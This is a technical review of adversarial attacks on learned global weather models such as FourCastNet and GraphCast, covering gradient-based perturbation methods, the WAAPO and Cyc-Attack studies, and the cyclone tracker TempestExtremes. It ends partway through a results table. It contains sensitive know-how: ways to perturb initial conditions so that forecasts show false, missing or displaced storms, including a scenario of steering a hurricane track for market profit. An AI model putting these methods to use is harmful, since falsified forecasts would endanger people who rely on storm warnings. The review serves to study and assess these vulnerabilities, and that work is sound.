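# Adversarial perturbations of learned global weather models

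## Learned weather models and adversarial examples

A learned weather model is a neural network, trained on past weather data, that computes the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. A physics-based model computes it by numerically solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Both start from an initial condition, a gridded estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity over the whole globe. Since late 2024, several research groups have computed small changes to that estimate, called adversarial perturbations, that make a learned model forecast a storm, a heat wave or heavy rain that will not come, or miss one that will. The idea comes from research on image recognition, where it is more than ten years old. It reached meteorology around the time national weather services began to issue forecasts from learned models.

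### The analysis and the training data

Weather measurements come from stations, buoys, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites, and are irregularly spaced across the atmosphere. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that enter a global forecast, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). Forecasting centres turn the measurements into a complete grid by data assimilation, which combines them with a short-range forecast from the previous cycle. The next forecast starts from this grid, called the analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), which is outlined in its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

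A single grid point illustrates the principle. Suppose the short-range forecast there is 10 °C and its error, called the background error, is typically 1 °C. A nearby station reports 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, partly because thermometers are imperfect and partly because the station is not exactly at the grid point. Assimilation finds the temperature x that minimises (x − 10)²/1² + (x − 12)²/2², which gives less weight to the more uncertain value. The minimum is at 10.4 °C, a fifth of the way from the forecast to the observation. This estimate still differs from the true temperature by an unknown amount, called the analysis error, which is typically 0.9 °C in this example. 4D-Var solves the same kind of problem for every variable at every grid point together, over a window of several hours, and one observation can also correct neighbouring points and related variables.

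To train a network, developers need decades of such analyses made in a uniform way. Most use ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced by running one fixed version of its assimilation system over the observations of past decades. ECMWF used that version for its daily forecasts in 2016, and global models generally train on about 40 years of the data (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). During training, the network receives one ERA5 state and estimates the state a few hours later. The training software compares the estimate with the ERA5 state for that hour and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Some developers then continue training, or fine-tune, the network on recent operational analyses.

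Fine-tuning improves the forecasts, but it also makes a model depend on one kind of analysis. Before ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started several learned models from the new analyses over a two-month trial. The upgrade improved the physics-based forecasts. Although nobody had designed the changes in the analyses to do harm, they made forecasts from GraphCast and two other fine-tuned models worse. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which had no fine-tuning, hardly changed. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20% in ECMWF's own learned model.

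### Rollout and the four models

A learned model predicts the weather one time step ahead, often six hours. For longer forecasts, the software feeds the model's output back in as its next input, a procedure called rollout. A ten-day forecast from a six-hour model takes forty steps, so the effect of any change to the initial condition passes through the network forty times.

Four models appear throughout the research on adversarial perturbations. A MeteoSwiss overview gives their release dates and grid spacings.

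| Model | Developer, first release | Grid spacing | Time step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA, February 2022 | 0.25° | 6 hours | one forecast |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei, November 2022 | 0.25° | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | one forecast |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind, December 2022 | 0.25° | 6 hours | one forecast |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 1°, later 0.25° | 12 hours | ensemble of sampled forecasts |

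*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an attack study of FourCastNet, gives the model's grid as 721 by 1440 points. That is just over a million points, spaced 0.25° apart (about 28 km at the equator), each with a set of weather variables. FourCastNet spreads information across the globe with Fourier transforms, while Pangu-Weather is a transformer of the kind developed for images, and GraphCast passes information along the edges of a mesh laid over the sphere. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, each with a different time step. Users combine them to make as few calls as possible, because every call adds some error.

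FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast always return the same forecast for the same initial condition, whereas GenCast can return different ones. GenCast is a diffusion model. For each 12-hour step, it starts with a field of random noise and removes the noise in a series of passes, each of which also takes in the current and previous states of the atmosphere. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so running the model many times gives an ensemble. The standard deviation among its members, called the ensemble spread, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The many passes make GenCast harder to attack, and Imgrund and colleagues had to approximate its calculations to attack it.

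### Learned models in operational use

As of late 2026, several weather services run learned global models operationally. ECMWF, an early adopter, made the single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational in February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble version operational on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Second versions of both went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The ensemble version is not a diffusion model and needs only one network call per forecast step (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*), so an attacker does not face the obstacle that GenCast presents.

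The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) in December 2025, according to its *Change Log*. An upgraded version took over on 27 July 2026, as set out in the National Weather Service notice *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). AIGFS is GraphCast with further training on American and European analyses. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that a 16-day forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model uses. NOAA also runs a 31-member learned ensemble and combines it with 31 physics-based forecasts to form a 62-member hybrid ensemble.

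Germany's weather service put its model AICON into operation on 2 March 2026. The model was trained on 15 years of global analyses from the service's own physics-based system, at a resolution of 13 km, rather than on ERA5, according to Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). Canada's learned model GEML, another descendant of GraphCast, steers the large-scale flow in a physics-based model, and Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) describes the hybrid as operational. Britain's FastNet is still in development, according to the Met Office.

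Most attack studies have tested older models. ECMWF ran FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast daily as experiments until May 2026, when it stopped because it considered them increasingly out of date. Findings about GraphCast are still relevant to current systems because the American and Canadian ones were developed from it, though further training may have changed how they respond to a perturbation. The weather services have also kept their physics-based models, and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, starts from the analysis that ECMWF's physics-based system produces.

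### Why a network supplies its own gradients

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations. Software can compute the derivative of each operation and combine them with the chain rule to get the derivative of the whole network. In each round of training, the software uses this method, called back-propagation, to work backwards from the forecast error and find how each weight contributed to it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the calculation back to the input. A single backward pass then gives the sensitivity of one chosen forecast quantity, such as the wind speed over Miami in five days, to every value in the initial condition. Testing those values one at a time would take millions of forecasts.

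Consider a toy atmosphere with two variables, *a* and *b*, and a model whose step is

new *a* = *a* + 3*b*,  new *b* = *a* × *b*.

From *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the first step gives *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, and the second gives *b* = 14. Working backward shows how the final *b* depends on the initial values. The final *b* is the product 7 × 2, so one extra unit of the intermediate *a* adds 2 to it and one extra unit of the intermediate *b* adds 7. To first order, one extra unit of the initial *a* adds 1 to the intermediate *a* and 2 to the intermediate *b*, which adds 1 × 2 + 2 × 7 = 16 to the final *b*. One extra unit of the initial *b* adds 3 to the intermediate *a* and 1 to the intermediate *b*, which adds 3 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 13. The gradient is therefore (16, 13).

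Someone who wants a higher forecast and may change each input by at most 0.01 will therefore raise both *a* and *b*, which raises the forecast by 0.29. Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amounts adds only 0.03, because the two effects nearly cancel. The contrast grows with more inputs. If *N* inputs have equal influence, the combined effect of changes that follow the gradient grows in proportion to *N*, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their effect grows only in proportion to √*N*. With a million inputs, the first effect is a thousand times the second. Inputs to real forecasts do not have equal influence, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why a model can be stable under random noise and still be sensitive to a computed perturbation. FourCastNet's developers added random noise to its initial conditions and found that the average of the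 resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one. Arif and colleagues, who cite that test, substantially shifted the same model's forecast with a perturbation computed from gradients.

Physics-based models have gradients too. A model's adjoint carries a gradient backwards from the forecast to the initial condition, and for a physics-based model specialists have to write and maintain it as separate code. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), says that cost and time rule out attacks on physics-based systems. This is probably too strong, since ECMWF's own data assimilation method, 4D-Var, relies on an adjoint. But anyone who downloads a learned model gets the equivalent of an adjoint with it, and can run it on far smaller computers than a physics-based model needs.

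### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy produced the best-known case a year later. Their classifier had labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, as in the toy example above. The classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

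Let *f* be the network, *X* the original input and *X′* the altered one, which must stay within a distance ε of *X*, called the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack seeks any *X′* within the budget for which *f*(*X′*) differs from *f*(*X*). A targeted attack seeks one for which *f*(*X′*) equals a result *t* that the attacker chose beforehand. These definitions fit weather forecasts less neatly than labels. A label either changes or stays the same, whereas almost any change to an initial condition alters the forecast a little, so an experimenter has to decide how far a forecast must move, or how close to the target it must come, to count as a success. More fundamentally, slightly altering the pixels in a picture of a panda leaves the correct label unchanged, but a slightly altered atmosphere may really develop into different weather, in which case a model that forecasts the difference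 has made no mistake.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Mahendran and colleagues also list a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the training method. White-box access is a realistic assumption in weather forecasting, though a generous one in many other fields, because developers have published most of the leading weather models. ECMWF, for example, has released AIFS v2, its current operational system, on a public model-sharing site.

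Access to the input is a much larger assumption. Arif and colleagues add their perturbation directly to the gridded initial condition. Imgrund and colleagues also alter the grid produced by assimilation, despite their title, and discuss falsified satellite data only as a motive for the limits they set. Assimilation would weight a falsified measurement against the short-range forecast, reducing its effect. In the single-point example above, moving the analysis by 0.1 °C requires falsifying a reading by 0.5 °C. Weather services also screen out implausible readings. Falsified measurements could affect forecasts more directly in systems that skip the analysis, such as a real-time prototype ECMWF now runs, but the published attacks do not address systems of this type.

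Mahendran and colleagues, writing in February 2026, knew of no such attack on an operational forecasting system; every case they found came from research.

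## An attack as an optimisation problem

To compute an adversarial perturbation, an attacker looks for the change δ to the initial condition *X* that brings the forecast as close as possible to a false forecast *t*:

minimise *L*(*f*(*X* + δ), *t*) over all δ in *S*.

Here *f* is the whole rollout up to the chosen lead time, *L* is the loss, a single number measuring how far the forecast is from the false one, and *S* is the set of perturbations the budget allows. Every attack combines a loss, a budget and a search method, and published results are hard to compare because these choices differ.

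### The loss

The most direct loss is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the target over all grid points and variables. It requires the attacker to supply a complete false forecast as the target. Imgrund and colleagues avoid this by splitting the loss into a part that selects a region and a part that computes one quantity there. In their example, the region is a box around London and the quantity is the negative of the lowest wind speed in the box. Lowering the loss therefore raises the lowest wind speed in the box. The loss has no target value, so it keeps falling for as long as that speed rises.

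In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) describe untargeted, targeted and semi-targeted attacks, the last of which move the forecast into a chosen range. They also measure the error outside the target area separately, because a perturbation that produces the intended heat wave over one city may spoil the forecast elsewhere.

If an untargeted attack uses the squared distance between the perturbed and original forecasts as its loss, the gradient is zero at the start because the two forecasts are identical. The attacker then has no direction to follow. The search must therefore start from a small random perturbation, or the loss must measure the distance from something other than the original forecast, such as the weather that actually followed.

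The software must also be able to differentiate the loss. Programs that find tropical cyclones in a forecast apply fixed rules and thresholds, which supply no gradient. To attack a predicted storm track, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) first trains a neural network to imitate such a program.

### The budget

The simplest budget is a box, in which no value may change by more than ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used boxes for images, where the altered picture is meant to look the same to a person. Weather fields have no such standard, and a change of 1 °C can't be compared directly with a change of 1 metre per second, so experimenters usually divide each variable by its standard deviation first. Two-metre temperature, for example, has a standard deviation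 of about 21 °C in the global data that Deng and colleagues used for FABLE, so an ε of 0.05 standard deviations allows a change of about 1 °C at every grid point.

Other budgets limit the perturbation as a whole. Imgrund and colleagues require the changes to each variable to average zero over the grid and to have a standard deviation below a set limit, which allows much larger changes at a few points. A third option replaces the fixed limit with a penalty added to the loss when the fields become implausible. A penalty is weaker than a limit, because moving the forecast far enough towards the target can outweigh it.

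### One step and many steps

For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately the sum of *g*ᵢδᵢ over all inputs, where *g* is the gradient of the loss. Inside a box, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The sum is lowest when each δᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to *g*ᵢ, so the best perturbed input is

*X′* = *X* − ε · sign(∇*L*).

This is the targeted form of the fast gradient sign method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method with a plus sign, to increase a classifier's error. It takes a single backward pass and changes every value by the full amount, however little that value affects the result, so on a weather model the perturbation covers the whole globe. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best step is proportional to the gradient, with most of the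 change at the most sensitive points.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*X*ₖ − α · sign(∇*L*)).

The projection Π moves any input outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. For a box, it cuts any change larger than ε in magnitude back to that limit. The gradient-sign method is the special case of one step with α = ε.

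In the toy atmosphere from the previous section, the two-step forecast of *b* is *a*²*b* + 3*ab*², which equals 14 for *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. An attacker wants a forecast of 20 and may change each variable by at most 0.2. The loss is (14 − 20)² = 36. Its gradient is 2 × (14 − 20) times the gradient of the forecast, (16, 13), which gives (−192, −156). Both components are negative, so the gradient-sign method raises both variables by 0.2. To first order, the forecast should rise to 14 + 0.2 × (16 + 13) = 19.8. The actual forecast from *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 2.2 is 20.59, because the forecast's gradient grows as *a* and *b* increase. The loss falls from 36 to 0.35.

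Projected gradient descent with α = 0.1 takes the forecast to 17.09 and then to 20.59. There the gradient changes sign, and the third step returns the forecast to 17.09. If the steps shrink during the search, it can settle on an increase of about 0.184 in each variable, which gives a forecast of 20 and leaves part of the budget unused. With a target of 25, each step after the second takes the variables outside the box, the projection returns them to 1.2 and 2.2, and the forecast stays at 20.59. No search method could do better, because 20.59 is the highest forecast that any input in the box produces.

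For a real network, nobody can read off the best possible result in this way, and a search might stop at a solution much worse than the best one. Mądry and colleagues examined this for image classifiers by restarting projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The searches ended at clearly different perturbations with nearly equal losses, so the researchers concluded that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better. This evidence comes from small pictures of digits and objects, and it may not extend to a forty-step weather forecast.

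Many attacks on weather models use Adam, an optimiser that developers also use to train networks. Adam keeps running averages of each input's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It therefore changes inputs with small but consistent gradients about as fast as inputs with large ones, and makes little change to inputs whose gradients keep switching sign.

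In the FABLE study, Deng and colleagues compared these search methods on a version of FourCastNet they had retrained to forecast only two-metre temperature, on a coarse grid of 2,048 points. For each of 3,000 test cases, they tried to raise or lower the forecast by 9 to 10 °C at one grid point about a day and a half ahead, with smaller changes around it. All values are in standardised units, and the errors are sums over grid points and times.

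| Search method | Error in target area | Error elsewhere | Change to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several random perturbations | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.171 |
| Gradient sign, one step | 21.3 | 3,003 | 0.100 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| Adam | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.021 |

The iterative methods came about thirty times closer to the target than the single-step gradient-sign method, while changing the input about a fifth as much. They took 150 seconds for 500 steps on a batch of 30 cases, compared with one second for the gradient-sign method. A weather model that resists a gradient-sign attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an iterative one. The advantage was much smaller for daily rainfall in a regional network for North America, where the error in the target area was 63.0 for both iterative methods and 69.0 for random noise. Rainfall is zero or close to zero in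 most places on most days, and turning a dry forecast into a very wet one took larger perturbations.

This version of FourCastNet also computes all twelve time steps at once from a series of past temperature maps, so the comparison involves no rollout. The comparison is better evidence about the search methods than about the global model.

### Gradient-sign perturbations of FourCastNet

Zhang, Song and colleagues tested the full global version of FourCastNet in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (December 2024). Four months later, Imgrund and colleagues described their attack as "the first attack targeting AI-based weather forecasting". The earlier test may have attracted less notice because it was untargeted and took up only a small part of a paper on neural networks in five sciences.

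Zhang and colleagues ran FourCastNet, using its published weights, on ten initial conditions from 2018. For each one, they ran an undisturbed forecast, a forecast with a gradient-sign perturbation of ε = 0.05, and a forecast with every value randomly raised or lowered by 0.05. The random perturbation is a well-designed control because both perturbations change every value by the same amount and differ only in the pattern of signs, so any difference between their effects must come from that pattern.

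The random changes had little visible effect on the forecast wind. The gradient-sign changes produced wind patterns absent from ERA5 and larger root-mean-square errors than either the random changes or no change. The paper shows these errors only in a graph, without values, but it does give numbers for an image classifier in the same comparison with ε = 0.1. The classifier labelled 89% of pictures correctly with or without random noise, and only 18% after a gradient-sign perturbation.

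The FourCastNet result is weaker evidence about initial conditions than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues perturbed the model's state at every step of the rollout, adding a new perturbation to the model's own output 28 times in a seven-day forecast. An attacker who can alter only the initial condition gets one perturbation, and the paper does not separate the effect of the first perturbation from that of the later ones. The loss also measured distance from the true state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows when a forecast is made.

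When Zhang and colleagues tested a chemistry model, they used a physics code to recalculate the energy of each perturbed methane molecule before judging the network's answer, because moving the atoms changes the true energy. For the weather, they made no such calculation and compared the perturbed forecasts with what the real atmosphere did, although a slightly different atmosphere would have developed differently. Their comparison with random noise partly addresses this problem by showing that FourCastNet is far more sensitive to some patterns than to others, but it does not show whether the atmosphere is sensitive to the same patterns.

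An untargeted test of this kind can show that small changes are enough to spoil a forecast. Testing whether someone could use such changes to produce a particular false forecast requires a target.

### WAAPO

Arif and colleagues set such a target for FourCastNet in December 2025. They used their method, Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization (WAAPO), to try to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the state of the atmosphere 120 hours after the start. The false forecast would show weather four days too early. The later state is a convenient target because it provides realistic values for all 20 of the model's variables. The two times are also exactly four days apart, so the daily temperature cycle is at the same point in both. The model produces the 24-hour forecast in four six-hour steps.

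Arif and colleagues first ran the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The resulting temperature forecast was closer to the target than to the true state at 24 hours, which they take as evidence that such models are not robust. But there is little evidence here of a weakness in FourCastNet. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the initial condition with the state of the atmosphere at 96 hours, and any good model, including a physics-based one, would then forecast something close to the state at 120 hours. Arif and colleagues accept that the unlimited attack is impractical, because a meteorologist could easily detect it.

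The full method restricts the perturbation with two masks. One selects variables, in these experiments only two-metre temperature. The other selects a region, a rectangle of 200 by 300 grid points over South America and the surrounding ocean, about 6% of the grid. After each step of the search, the software sets the perturbation to zero for all other variables and outside the rectangle. This is a projection like the one in projected gradient descent, but it restricts which values can change without limiting the size of the changes.

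Two penalties take the place of a limit on size. For each variable and each time step of the forecast before the last, starting with the perturbed initial condition, WAAPO adds to the loss

0.01 × max(0, largest absolute value − *m*) + 0.01 × max(0, roughness − *r*).

The first term penalises values outside the normal range. The limit *m* is meant to be the largest value the variable reaches in a five-day forecast. Roughness is the total variation of the field, the sum of the differences between neighbouring grid points, and *r* is its average over the same five days. Each penalty is zero up to its limit and then grows in proportion to the excess.

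The range penalty is a very loose restriction. It depends only on the most extreme value anywhere on the globe, so the temperature over Brazil could change by many degrees without incurring it. It is also tiny compared with the main loss, which the paper defines as a sum of squares over more than 20 million values. A field that exceeds its limit by one unit adds only 0.01. For 19 of the 20 variables, the appendix lists values of *m* between about 0.00000006 and 0.000005, which cannot be the maxima of weather fields in any usual unit. If the program really used these numbers, the penalty applied to practically every state, including normal ones.

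The roughness penalty made the perturbation over South America blend into its surroundings. Without it, the perturbation appeared as a coarse patch with obvious edges.

Arif and colleagues ran Adam for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. When they restricted the attack to temperature, the gradients sometimes became extremely large, the loss jumped up and down, and the search did not converge. It converged after they adjusted the learning rate during the search and used gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length but keeps its direction.

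Changing only two-metre temperature, over the whole globe, worked nearly as well as changing all 20 variables, and the temperature forecast again came close to the target. The perturbation was smaller in total size than the random noise FourCastNet's developers had used, though all of it was in one variable.

The regional attack was less successful. It changed the forecast over South America and left other regions largely unchanged, but the South American temperatures still did not resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local perturbation by mixing information between regions. This is plausible, since a continent's weather a day ahead depends partly on air that starts outside it. The loss may also have contributed. According to the published formula, it compares all 20 variables over the whole globe with the target, while the attacker could change only one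 variable in 6% of the grid. Much of the loss was therefore beyond the attacker's influence, and a loss that covered only South American temperatures might have led to a closer match.

This failure is more informative than the unconstrained success because it suggests that making the model produce a chosen forecast is considerably harder than disturbing its forecast, at least for an attacker who can change only one variable in one region.

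The evidence is thin, however. Arif and colleagues describe one initial condition, the first in a series of ERA5 states from 2018, and present their results mainly as maps. They do not report how far the perturbed forecast remained from the target or what share of attempts succeeded, and they do not define how close a forecast must come to count as a success. On the map shown, the perturbed forecast resembles the target more than the truth, but the paper does not show how the attack would perform on another date or in another season. They also did not run random noise under the same masks, the control that made the earlier FourCastNet test persuasive. The study shows that a targeted attack on FourCastNet can work for at least one forecast, but its results are not enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

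### Gradients over longer rollouts

Four steps is short for a weather forecast. Back-propagation through a rollout multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives for each step. If each multiplication enlarged the gradient by 10%, it would be 45 times as large after the forty steps of a ten-day forecast, and if each shrank it by 10%, less than 2% would remain. In a real model some patterns grow and others fade, so the gradient comes to consist mainly of the growing ones.

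A large gradient helps an attacker because a small change then has a large effect, but it predicts that effect reliably over a shorter distance. In the toy atmosphere, raising both variables by 0.2 adds 14% more to the forecast of *b* after two forecast steps than the gradient predicts. After a third step, the combined gradient has grown from 29 to 559, and the actual change exceeds the predicted one by 27%. The search must therefore take smaller steps as the lead time grows, or it will repeatedly overshoot.

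The best evidence on long rollouts comes from meteorologists who wanted to improve forecasts. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) solved the same kind of optimisation problem, but their target was the weather that actually followed. They backpropagated through every step of a one-degree version of GraphCast. Beyond about five days, the search became difficult because it could get stuck in the loss function's many flat regions and narrow valleys.

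They solved this by lengthening the forecast gradually. They began with a two-day window, ran 100 rounds of Adam, used the result as the starting point for a window three days longer, and repeated the process. For windows longer than 14 days, they also lowered the learning rate. They switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers because the necessary adjustments had become too small for 32-bit arithmetic to preserve. They reached 32 days, or 128 steps, in about four hours per case on one graphics processor, whose 80 GB of memory prevented them from going further.

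In a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), the same two researchers divided the learning rate by the length of the window, because each update affects the loss more strongly at longer lead times. They also found that small-scale noise can build up in the computed initial condition. GraphCast removes much of this noise in its first step, so the noise hardly affects the later forecast, and minimising the loss does little to remove it. They therefore added a penalty on small-scale roughness, much as Arif and colleagues did to hide the edges of their patch.

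Long rollouts therefore don't prevent an attacker from computing a perturbation, provided the search proceeds gradually. But Vonich and Hakim steered the model towards weather that the real atmosphere produced from nearly the same initial state. A false forecast for ten days ahead may be much further from anything that a small change to the initial condition can produce.

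## False and missing storms in cyclone tracking

GraphCast and similar models do not output storms directly, so meteorologists find tropical cyclones in a forecast with a separate program called a tracker. The tracker searches the forecast fields for the features of a cyclone and links the matching locations into a path. Whether a forecast contains a storm therefore depends partly on the tracker's rules. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, released in June 2025, is a partial exception because its training data also include 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

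### The rules of TempestExtremes

Deng and colleagues used an open-source tracker, TempestExtremes, in their attack on storm tracks. Ullrich, Zarzycki and colleagues (2021), in *TempestExtremes v2.1*, give its settings for tropical cyclones. The program works in two stages on fields six hours apart. It first examines each time separately and keeps a point as a candidate if it meets three conditions:

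- The point is a minimum of sea-level pressure, and the pressure rises by at least 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5° (about 610 km).
- The air above is warm. Warm air expands, so the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure levels is thicker over a cyclone's centre. Its thickness must have a peak within 1° of the centre and fall by at least 6 metres within 6.5°. This excludes most mid-latitude storms.
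- No deeper minimum lies within 6°.

The second stage joins candidates into tracks. A storm may move at most 8° between successive detections, may go undetected for up to 24 hours, and must last at least 54 hours. Three conditions must each hold at ten or more of the six-hourly times: the strongest wind within 2° of the centre reaches 10 metres per second, the centre lies between 50°S and 50°N, and the centre is over ground below 150 metres.

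Cyclone-tracking rules miss storms and report false ones even without an attack. In ERA5, TempestExtremes finds 78% of recorded tropical cyclones and 95% of those with winds above 33 metres per second. However, 14% of its tracks match no recorded cyclone. In *TempestExtremes*, Ullrich and Zarzycki (2017) suspected that no single set of criteria could find every storm without false alarms, and recommended running several sets of thresholds and variables.

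Such rules supply no useful gradient. Suppose a forecast cyclone lasts for exactly ten time steps, with winds of 12 metres per second at nine of them and 9.8 at the other. The tracker reports no storm, and it still reports none if the weakest wind rises to 9.9. At 10.0, the whole 54-hour track appears. The derivative of the tracker's output with respect to that wind is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so back-propagation does not reveal that a slightly stronger wind would help.

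### What counts as a false or missed storm

Attack experiments usually compare a perturbed forecast with the unperturbed one. In these comparisons, a false storm appears only in the perturbed forecast, a missed storm appears only in the unperturbed forecast, and a displaced storm appears in both but follows a different path. Forecasters compare a forecast with the weather that followed, so for them a false storm can also be an ordinary model error. In early August 2025, several models showed a system ahead of Hurricane Erin that did not develop, and The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* counts it as a false alarm.

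These definitions work less well for borderline storms. If a perturbation lowers the weakest wind in the example above from 10.1 to 9.9 metres per second, TempestExtremes drops the track and an experimenter records a missed storm. A forecaster would see the same low in the same place on the maps and would probably not call it missed. The result also depends on the tracker's settings. *Tropical Cyclones analysis with TempestExtremes*, from the US climate-modelling project ACME, gives a configuration that requires winds of 17.5 metres per second at six time steps, so a storm with steady winds of 12 would never count. The evaluation in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) accepts tracks that last only 12 hours. A false or missed storm is convincing evidence that an attack succeeded only if it remains false or missed under reasonable changes to such thresholds.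 Forecasters use cut-offs too, though. The US National Hurricane Center publishes tables of its track and intensity errors that leave out depressions, which are weaker than storms.

A forecaster would classify a displaced track as one storm with a track error and measure the error as a distance. For the public, however, the same error can amount to a missed storm on one coast and a false storm on another. Counting the storms in the forecast would not detect this error, because the total is still correct.

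Forecasters treat a storm with the right track and the wrong intensity as an intensity error, not as a false or missed storm. The National Hurricane Center verifies track, intensity and the formation of new storms separately. Learned models often make intensity errors without being attacked. In 2025, ECMWF's learned model forecast hurricane tracks better than its physics-based one but showed essentially no skill for intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, attributes weak intensity forecasts to coarse grids in physics-based global models and to the training data in learned ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that GenCast and a newer Google model, FGN, still underestimated cyclone winds in 2025 after fine-tuning on operational data. An attacker who halved a hurricane's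 forecast winds without moving it might leave the TempestExtremes track intact, since the threshold is only 10 metres per second. But a model that habitually underestimates winds can push a marginal storm below that threshold without any attack.

### A differentiable stand-in for the tracker

Deng and colleagues' method, Cyc-Attack, imitates the tracker with DeepLabV3+, a network for outlining objects in photographs. The network takes the tracker's input fields (sea-level pressure, layer thickness, wind speed and elevation) at one time and outputs the probability of a cyclone in each cell of a 1° grid. The attacker can back-propagate through this network, then run the real tracker on the result to check whether the attack worked.

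Cyclones are so rare that it is difficult to train a network to detect them. The test maps contained 578 storm cells and about 41.7 million storm-free ones, so a network that never reported a storm would be right for more than 99.99% of cells. Deng and colleagues used a loss that gives little weight to cells the network already classifies confidently. They also widened each storm label from one cell to a small disc whose values decrease away from the centre.

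With single-cell labels, the network found 99% of storm cells but also flagged 0.67% of storm-free cells, which is about 400 false locations scattered over the globe on every map. With labels that had a radius of two cells, it found 81% of storm cells and flagged only 0.02% of the others, roughly a dozen per map. The researchers chose this second version. It copies the tracker, TempestExtremes, imperfectly, so the attack has to allow for its errors. In some places, the network's output already matches the attacker's target but the tracker's does not. An ordinary search would stop changing these places, so Cyc-Attack gives them full weight in the loss to make the search continue.

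The search itself is projected gradient descent towards a chosen storm path, which Cyc-Attack also widens. Widening the path reduces scattered false storms, but it gives the tracker more candidates to join, and the resulting track can zigzag conspicuously. To prevent this, the method multiplies each step by

exp(−*d*²/2σ²),

where *d* is the distance to the nearest point on the original or the target path and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Cells on either path change by the full step and distant cells hardly change. An added penalty discourages whatever distant changes remain.

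### Moving storms in GraphCast's output

Deng and colleagues illustrate the idea with Hurricane Irene, which struck the US East Coast in 2011. In their scenario, an attacker alters a ten-day GraphCast forecast so that TempestExtremes shows Irene heading towards a region with many oil refineries. The false track disrupts energy markets, which the attacker profits from, and leaves the East Coast underprepared.

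The systematic tests used the 149 of 285 GraphCast forecasts in which the tracker found at least one cyclone. For each cyclone, a program generated a target path that started at the same point and covered the same distance at each step, but turned progressively away from the original. Any other cyclones in the forecast were meant to keep their original paths. The experiments therefore cover only displaced storms, and do not test whether an attacker could create a cyclone over an empty ocean or remove one without putting it somewhere else.

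A target counts as detected if at least half of its points lie within 1° of the closest track that TempestExtremes finds. A false alarm is a track that does not overlap the target or touches it only at the start. Under this rule, the original storm counts as a false alarm if the attack fails to remove it, even if the original forecast was correct. The table compares Cyc-Attack with three other gradient methods that used the same stand-in.

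| Method | Detected, larger set | False alarms, larger set | Mean change, larger set | Detected, ten samples | False alarms, ten samples | Mean change, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-based | 32% | 14% | 0.0459 | 22% | 59% | 0.0466 |
| Projected gradient descent | 10% | 60% | 0.1752 | 2% | 88% | 0.1948 |
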